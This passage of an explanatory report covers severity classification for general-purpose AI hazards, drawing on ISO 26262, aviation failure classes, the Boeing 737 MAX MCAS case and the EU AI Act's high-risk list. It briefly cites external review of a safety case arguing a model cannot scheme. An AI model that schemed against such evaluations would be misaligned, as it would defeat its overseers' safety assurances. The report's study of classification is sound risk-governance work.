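# Assigning severity classes to hazards from general-purpose AI systems

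## Severity classes and the difficulty with general-purpose AI

A severity class is a grade that engineers give to a hazard, or to the system that carries it, according to how bad the resulting harm could be. Many industries that build dangerous things use such a scale. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists aviation's five categories of failure, from No Effect to Catastrophic, alongside the scales of other industries. Nuclear facilities have hazard categories, and microbiology laboratories have biosafety levels. The class determines how much proof of safety the builder must provide. A fault that could kill someone calls for more testing and more backup equipment than one that could only annoy them, so the builder needs to know the class before most of the safety work begins.

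Developers and regulators now want to grade general-purpose AI models in the same way. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, other companies build it into their own products, and it has no single intended use. But grading a system by the worst harm it could do requires a list of its uses, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose model.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a language model whose output disadvantages some groups of people. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as critical, because such text could incite or radicalise readers and leave several people injured. Khlaaf rates its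 likelihood as occasional, a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

The evidence bar is the amount and quality of safety evidence that a builder must produce before a system may go into use. It rises with the class. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) states the principle in its usual engineering form: a system whose failure could kill needs far more stringent evidence than one whose failure causes a minor inconvenience. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

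### How carmakers assign a class

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in production road vehicles. It dates from 2011, and the second edition of its part on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that come from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers take one function of the car, list the ways it could malfunction, and imagine each malfunction in a series of driving situations. They then rate every pairing of malfunction and situation on three factors:

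- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive, or that kill).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the car is in the situation, and does not measure how often the part fails. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time gets E4.
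- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures whether the driver or other people nearby could still avoid the harm.

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard lists the combinations in a table, which Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, reproduces by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any factor, gives "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. Raising the severity or the exposure never lowers the level, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts among the standard's core principles.

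Becker, Brewer and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System*, worked through the method for the US road safety agency. In a steer-by-wire car no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels in normal operation; a computer reads the driver's movement and turns the wheels by motor. One hazard is that the car steers when nobody has asked it to. The team rated this hazard in 14 driving situations, which they built from the car's speed, the type of road and the presence of pedestrians. Five of the 14 show the range:

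| Driving situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 km/h in a car park, no pedestrians | S0 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| Below 40 km/h in a car park, pedestrians present | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Below 40 km/h on a city street, pedestrians present | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| 100 to 130 km/h on a country road | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| 130 km/h or more on a country road | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

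The fastest situation gets a lower level than the one above it because people drive at that speed less often. ISO 26262 requires the hazard as a whole to take the highest level that any situation produced, so unintended steering is ASIL D. If the rear wheels of the same car instead turn inward and drag, the worst result is a gentle rear-end collision. Becker and colleagues rated this fault S1, E4 and C2 in its worst situations, which makes it ASIL A.

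In practice, the requirements at level D are much stricter than those at level A. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, and how strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the level. One method is independent parallel redundancy, in which a second, preferably dissimilar program does the same job alongside the main one. According to the table reproduced in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), this method has no recommendation at A or B, a recommendation at C and a strong one at D. For testing, it is enough up to level C that the tests cover every branch of the code. At D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each separate condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) describes as difficult to generate.

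Schildbach gives the first edition's figures for hardware. The target for random failures that defeat a safety goal is 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 per billion hours at B and C. To rely on a part's record in the field instead of the development process, a carmaker must show an incident rate below 1 per billion hours at D, or below 1,000 at A. On that measure, the requirement is a thousand times stricter for the steering function than for the rear-wheel function.

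Taking the worst result causes no problems here because engineers keep the set of situations small and closed. They rate one function at a time, consider only malfunctions, and judge exposure under "normal or reasonably foreseeable vehicle use", in the words of *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hazard analysis. The table doesn't include a driver who aims a working car at a crowd. A companion standard covers foreseeable misuse, and security engineering covers deliberate attacks on the car's electronics. If carmakers had to count every deliberate act of violence, every car with working steering would get S3, and the rating would not distinguish a small city car from a lorry.

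### Why the worst case puts every model at the top

Worst-case classification means giving a system the class of the most harmful use anyone could make of it. Write U(X) for the set of uses of a system X, and s(u) for the severity of the harm that a use u could lead to. The rule is then:

class of X = the maximum of s(u) over all u in U(X)

U is a short list for a car function, but it is open for a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines open-ended domains as settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford research group, calls a complete map of harm scenarios for general-purpose AI "difficult or impossible". In an open set, someone can always describe another use, including one that ends in the worst harm on the scale. The maximum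 is then the top class for every general-purpose model, so the class cannot separate a weak model from a strong one.

The argument depends on the claim that every general-purpose AI system has some use that reaches the top severity class. The claim holds because a worst-case rule requires only a conceivable scenario in which the system contributes to a catastrophe, however small or poorly performed its part, and even if nobody would ever try it. An unlimited range of uses would not prove the claim by itself, since a thermostat can be exposed to endlessly many temperatures without any of them leading to mass deaths.

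Suppose we have to grade three systems on a severity scale with four classes. Class 1 is inconvenience or lost money, class 2 is injury, class 3 is the death of one or a few people, and class 4 is the death of many.

A hospital uses the narrow translation tool to translate the written instructions that patients take home. The small chatbot answers questions about orders on a shop's website, though it will talk about other things if a customer insists. The frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can write and run programs, browse the web and operate other software. A software company runs it on sealed test machines, where an engineer approves each change.

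If each system is classed by its worst conceivable use, all three are class 4. A terrorist group could put a foreign weapons manual through the translation tool, but it could also hire a translator. A would-be poisoner could ask the shop's chatbot about chemistry and get one useful sentence, but that sentence is in any school textbook. The frontier model could plan an attack on a power grid and carry out much of it, and it is the only one of the three that would do work the attackers might be unable to do themselves.

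Investigating more of a model's uses does not solve this problem. Adding a use to the set can raise the maximum severity but never lower it, so further study will only give a team more reasons to assign the top class. Adding grades does not help either. ISO 26262 has a single grade for fatal injuries, and a scale for AI could reasonably distinguish one death from a thousand, but the same scenarios that reached the old top grade would reach the new one.

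Schildbach describes how all the software on a shared control unit in a car takes the highest level assigned to any program there, unless the engineers put the programs in separate partitions and prove that they cannot interfere with each other. A general-purpose model has no such partitions by default. The same network writes birthday poems and answers questions about toxins, so the worst use sets the class for the whole model.

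If every model is in the top class, it also becomes hard to set a suitable standard of evidence. A regulator could demand top-class evidence from everyone, which the maker of a small chatbot could never afford. Or it could lower the standard until the small maker can meet it, but then a frontier developer could also pass with the weaker evidence. Khlaaf reached a similar conclusion about the assessor's task, arguing that without a defined set of operating conditions, the number of applications makes the evaluation of general models "intractable".

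### The laptop and the encyclopedia

An obvious objection is that a worst-case rule would also put laptops and encyclopedias in class 4, because a laptop or a good encyclopedia article on explosives could help someone plan a massacre. Nobody asks a laptop maker for the evidence that a reactor builder must supply, and it would be absurd to start.

The objection is a sound criticism of worst-case classification, which puts everything in the top class, whether or not it involves AI. It does not show that AI models are as harmless as laptops. People who want stricter treatment for a frontier model will answer that the model may supply expertise and take steps by itself, whereas a laptop does neither. That is a good answer, but anyone who gives it has abandoned worst-case classification, because it relies on what the model can do rather than on what someone can imagine.

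The laptop and the encyclopedia lack marginal risk, the harm that a thing adds beyond what people could already do by other available means. Suppose a group with textbooks and a search engine has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack. With the shop's chatbot the chance is 2.1%, and with the frontier model it is 10%. The chatbot adds a tenth of a percentage point and the frontier model adds eight points, although the attack is equally severe in both cases. Some tests of AI models already make this kind of comparison. Caputo and colleagues cite biological evaluations that measure how much a model improves people's ability to make dangerous agents over a baseline such as simple internet search.

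How much a model adds to a hazard depends heavily on the baseline. Taking away one laptop makes no difference to an attacker, who can buy another, but a world without any computers would be very different for attackers and everyone else. The baseline also moves as new models are released. If a group's chance of a successful attack is 2% with textbooks and 10% with models already on sale, and the next frontier model raises it to 11%, the developer can truthfully report an increase of one point over existing models, even though the increase over textbooks has grown to nine. Many such small increases can add up to a large danger without any single release appearing to be the cause.

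Marginal risk is also less useful for assessing malfunctions than for assessing misuse. If a hospital's translation tool leaves the phrase "once a day" in English, a Spanish reader could read *once* as the Spanish word for eleven. That error endangers the patient regardless of what other tools are on the market.

### Three ways of limiting the set

A severity class can distinguish between models only if assessors narrow the set of uses they consider. They can limit the set according to the model's capabilities, where people use it, or what someone could plausibly do with it.

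Classifying by capability means considering only the uses that the model can carry out. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that moves a model into a higher class, and tests for it. Caputo and colleagues explain that most AI risk management has taken this approach because the tests are fairly simple to run and the developer does not have to estimate how likely a harm is. However, a test only establishes the minimum a model can do. A model that fails may succeed next month for a user with better prompts or tools. Abilities are also uneven, so a model can do poorly on the tested task but well on a closely related, dangerous one.

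Deployment context covers where a system is used, who uses it, and what tools, permissions and oversight it has. Khlaaf proposes that developers borrow the operational design domain from automated driving. This is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, and assessors look for hazards within those conditions. This approach is the closest to the method for cars, where context already changes the level. Schildbach points out that controllability generally rises to C3 in a highly automated vehicle, because the person inside may be unable to take over. That change raises the level for unintended steering on the city street from C to D, even though the steering hardware is the same. An AI system's class holds only while its deployment context stays the same, and a developer who sells access to thousands of companies, or publishes the model for anyone to download,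 has little control over that context.

A third approach is to identify the worst plausible misuse, meaning the most harmful thing that some real person or group might well attempt, given their motives, skill and access to the model. This requires knowledge of the attackers as well as the model, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that government institutes may be better placed than companies to supply some of it. Marginal risk fits most naturally into this approach, because a group that gains nothing from the model has little reason to use it. But deciding what is plausible requires judgement, and there is hardly any evidence to base it on for attacks that have never happened.

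Applied to the invented systems, the rules disagree:

| System | Worst conceivable use | Capability | Deployment context | Worst plausible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation tool in a hospital | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Small chatbot on a shop's website | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier model on sealed test machines | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Classifying by capability puts the frontier model in class 4, assuming tests show it can break into a power grid's control systems. The chatbot is in class 2 because it can give fluent but wrong advice about medicines. Classifying by deployment context reverses the order, because a mistranslated dose can kill a patient, while the worst the frontier model can do on its sealed machines is waste a week of an engineer's time. Under plausible misuse, a scammer might use either of the smaller systems to write letters, and criminals who rent the frontier model elsewhere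 might use it to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom, which could kill patients.

The right column depends on who is using the grade. The grade for deployment context serves the hospital well, but it would badly mislead a developer deciding whether to sell the frontier model to the general public.

### Severity classes and risk classes

Another way to deal with far-fetched uses is to keep them all and weight each by its likelihood. The terrorist's use of the translation tool then stays in the set but gets almost no weight. Caputo and colleagues define their risk tiers this way, as categories of expected harm.

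Weighting harm by its probability turns a severity class into a risk class. For example, a hazard that would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly probability of one in 100,000 has an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. A hazard that would kill one person and has a yearly probability of one in ten has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year. The first is far more severe, but the second has ten times the expected harm, so a severity class would rank the first higher and a risk class would rank the second higher. A limit on plausibility still produces a severity class, because it excludes uses below the limit and counts those above it in full.

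By this definition an ASIL is a risk class, and only the S rating is strictly a severity class. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 assesses risk implicitly through its three factors. In the steering table, for example, driving above 130 km/h gets a lower level than driving at 120 km/h because it is rarer, although it is no less deadly.

However, the standard counts only some likelihoods. It includes exposure, which concerns the driving situation and for which the German car industry association publishes tables of values. It excludes the reliability of the carmaker's own safeguards. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers rate the function "without internal safety mechanisms". If safeguards counted, a carmaker could assume that they work, use that assumption to claim a lower level, and then need less evidence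 that they work. Engineers establish residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are counted, at the end of the process.

AI developers who use risk classes have to watch for the same circularity, with much poorer data. No one has statistics on how often a capable group attempts a biological attack with a chatbot's help. Caputo and colleagues favour quantitative estimates where modelling is possible but accept that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably large. If one analyst puts the probability of an attack at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, the expected harm differs a thousandfold, and which estimate is used can determine the class.

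### The developer's interest in a lower class

A higher severity class costs the developer money, takes more time, and may hold up a release altogether. The developer earns revenue once the product ships, while much of the harm from a bad classification would fall on other people. Yet the developer usually assigns the class, because it knows the system best. Caputo and colleagues observe that companies decide which levels of risk are acceptable where regulators have not stepped in. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* names confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons to have outsiders check developers' safety cases.

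The result can be under-classification, where a system is placed in a lower class than its hazards warrant. This can happen without dishonesty, because easy tests, a narrow account of the deployment or a strict reading of "plausible" will each lower the class, and each is defensible. Even the car standard, with its closed list of situations, leaves room for this. If a fault would be fatal and uncontrollable, an engineer unsure whether to rate exposure as E3 or E4 is choosing between ASIL C and ASIL D, and under the 2011 figures ASIL C allows ten times as many random hardware failures.

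## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer rates its own hazard

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner entered passenger service in May 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had considered this kind of malfunction years earlier and had put it in a class for failures that make a flight harder to manage but do not destroy the aircraft.

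An airliner's hazards are much easier to classify than those of a general-purpose AI model. An airliner has few uses, trained professionals operate it, and regulators have studied airliner failures for decades. Boeing still rated the hazard too low, mainly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. The aircraft has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

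### Aviation's failure classes

Aviation's scale has four classes above No Effect:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability allowed per flight hour | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No numerical analysis needed |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Each supporting system meets the requirements for the class |
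| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million | Combinations of failures, as well as single ones, stay within the limit |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | As for hazardous, and no single failure can cause it |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the limits for minor and hazardous failures. The other two limits are customary in the industry. For the review, experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the MAX's certification.

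A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, flies 3,200 hours a day in total. A failure at the highest rate allowed for the major class would happen in that fleet about once a month. At the hazardous limit it would happen about once in nine years, and at the catastrophic limit about once in 850 years. Engineers who put a catastrophic failure in the major class therefore accept a rate 10,000 times too high.

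A hazard's severity class also affects how many sensors a system needs. A single broken sensor is allowed to cause a major failure if it breaks rarely enough, but no single broken part is allowed to cause a catastrophic one. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not rate unintended MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

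### How Boeing arrived at "major"

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had rated two hazards from unintended MCAS activation in normal flight, both as major. In one of them, MCAS moves the stabiliser as far as its software allows, which later happened in the crashes.

Boeing's pilots had tested this hazard in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them, feel the control column growing heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing concluded that a crew would recognise these signs, could return to level flight with the column or the electric trim switches, and would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

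The engineers did not simulate the cause of the malfunction. On the MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differ. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to handle instead of the several confusing ones that a broken sensor would cause at once. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment covered the combined effect of these warnings.

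Boeing also rated one MCAS failure as hazardous, but applied a discount to it. The limit for that class is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range:

probability of failure × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours, a looser limit than the one for a major failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard industry method. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests, and they should not have used it to meet a safety limit.

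### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers had come to assume the same four seconds when designing aircraft. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded within that time would face a little over one degree of unwanted movement, which Boeing considered easy to overcome.

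Little evidence supported the four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance, and traced the three-second reaction time to an era when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance was also written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so Boeing did not have to justify the usual figure.

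In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced this result through Boeing's internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The documents gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time and recorded that a reaction of more than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. Boeing did not report the result to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

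The same malfunction was therefore major if the pilot took four seconds to respond and catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to rate controllability separately, but Boeing built the pilot's response into the severity class. An FAA engineer who saw only the word "major" could not tell how much the rating depended on the pilot responding quickly and correctly.

### More authority, same rating

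MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In flight tests, the MAX handled poorly when it approached a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made the pilot's reaction time matter more. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS reached the old limit in just over two seconds, before the pilot was assumed to respond. It took about nine seconds to reach the new limit, so a pilot who took that long to respond would face more than twice as much movement as one who took four seconds. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot had used the trim switches if the sensor still showed a high angle.

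Boeing revisited the rating by having pilots try the new version in a motion simulator, and the NTSB reports that Boeing left the classification unchanged as a result. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment, the document meant to show that the design met its safety requirements. That assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which had only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, which Boeing explained by saying it regarded high speed as the critical case.

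Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a colleague's reply that it probably was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim. The engineer who asked this had also asked, six months earlier, whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly.

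Boeing also missed the problem in a separate analysis of combined failures, for a different reason. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it had studied only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. That case was already classed as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from one sensor alone looked less serious and was more likely, but with MCAS it could now bring down the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA stop accepting a single worst-case scenario as covering all the others. Worst-case classification can fail this way even when the list of possible failures is short, because once the worst case is in the top class, engineers have less reason to examine the rest.

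Boeing had already fitted a safer version of MCAS to the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the column.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started at liftoff, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times over the last six minutes. Eventually the pilots no longer fully countered the movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

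The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several activations, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Their flight shows that pilots could survive the malfunction, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise it at once, and this crew did not.

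After the crash, the FAA told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure when a false sensor reading set off the nose-down movement. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. After two MCAS activations, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data indicated that the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground with 157 people on board.

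The NTSB compared the crews' responses on all three flights with Boeing's assumptions and found that they differed from one another and that none matched what Boeing had expected. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots, and it made seven recommendations to the FAA. These also covered other airliners, because their manufacturers may have made similar assumptions. The NTSB stressed in a press release that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its findings do not show how much better a different crew would have done.

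The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. In effect, engineers would have to ask how bad the outcome would be if the pilots did not respond as planned. But pilots do prevent accidents, and a manufacturer that could never count on them would have to build expensive protection against faults that crews handle easily. The recommendation therefore does not automatically move these hazards up a class.

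### Boeing employees as the FAA's inspectors

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Many countries have similar arrangements, because regulators cannot employ enough specialists to check everything themselves. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

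The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. It initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans, but by November 2016 Boeing's unit had 79 of the 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated one approval in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

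Even with more engineers, the FAA would have struggled to find the error. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and Boeing had not updated its certification plans to cover the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and the assumptions behind the ratings stayed in Boeing's internal files. The low rating also made close attention less likely. The committee argues that the FAA would have examined MCAS more closely if Boeing had classed it as safety-critical.

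The committee blamed delegation itself for creating conflicts of interest, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. It found that the FAA had not been involved enough with MCAS, and thought greater involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

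### Training costs and motive

The FAA uses a scale from Level A to Level E to set the training pilots need before they move from one version of an aircraft to another. Pilots can complete Level B with lectures or a computer course. Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft, which costs airlines far more and takes much more of pilots' time. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo, and it wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training for the MAX. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that this was a design objective.

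MCAS threatened that objective. Boeing employees who met in 2013 worried that presenting it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". An entry about the same question in Boeing's tracking system contained the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group decided to call the software MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

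Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In its replies to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said its employees had repeatedly described MCAS by name to regulators and airlines, and had told them it was new. It also said it had told the FAA about the low-speed version, and FAA staff had watched it work in test flights. Its specialists had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and judged that pilots could handle it with well-understood techniques. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, said the company left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules.

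These documents prove that Boeing employees wanted to limit training and regulatory work and chose how to describe MCAS with that aim, but not that anyone rated the hazard as major to save money. Engineers acting in good faith could have reached that rating, because it follows from assumptions that Boeing applied to every aircraft. The 2012 result weakens this explanation, since Boeing knew that a slow response could be catastrophic and kept the rating anyway. The committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had withheld information deliberately or through poor judgement.

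In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the expansion of MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The case concerned the information the FAA group used to decide on pilot training, and did not establish why the hazard rating had stayed the same.

### Changes since 2020

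The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser among the safety issues it reviewed before the MAX returned to service. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can overcome it with the control column.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate the review of a safety assessment for critical design features. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf.

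In 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments, based on recommendations an advisory group had made more than two decades earlier. The rule itself now states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. But manufacturers still propose the severity classes for their own aircraft, so this protection applies only if they recognise a failure as catastrophic.

The consequences for the MAX continue. The FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026. *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (OPB, 2026) reports that the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it also triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. These requirements, set by a 2022 law, include an additional source of angle-of-attack data, calculated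 from other instruments, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

Boeing has meanwhile regained some of its delegated powers. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA again allowed the company to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). Such a certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Issuing one does not involve reassessing the severity ratings on which the FAA approved that design.

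## The EU AI Act's high-risk list: classification by intended use

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by what their providers intend them for. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Under the Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk and software that sorts holiday photographs is not, even if both run on the same model.

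The Act avoids the main problem with worst-case classification because it counts only the uses for which the provider offers the system. Those uses are few enough to check against a list, but the provider decides what they are. A system's class therefore depends on its provider's own description of it, much as Boeing's rating of MCAS depended on the company's own assumption about pilots.

### How the Act sorts systems

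The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal if they meet a long set of requirements. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The remaining systems have no special duties. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places most commercial chatbots in the transparency level.

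Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk level. One is for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by a third party. The other route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas:

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
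| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping the electricity supply safe |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's credit |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Influencing the outcome of an election |

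A system falls under this second route if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider has to decide whether the system has a listed use before it goes on the market.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list of uses as exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in a sensitive area. Software that shows a job advertisement to selected people is on the list because it affects who hears about the vacancy, but software that places advertisements promoting the company as an employer, without mentioning a vacancy, is not. Similarly, a system that scores a person's credit is high-risk, while one that scores only companies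 is not, even if many jobs depend on the loan.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, but a provider using Annex III estimates neither. Legislators made that judgement when they wrote the list, and the provider only compares the system's intended purpose with the entries. This makes classification easy but coarse. A tool that ranks applicants for a summer job is in the same class as one that helps decide asylum claims.

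The class determines how much evidence the provider must produce. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this check itself. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

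A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by promising that a person will check the results. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. ISO 26262 likewise excludes a car's own safeguards when rating hazards.

### A law written for single-purpose software

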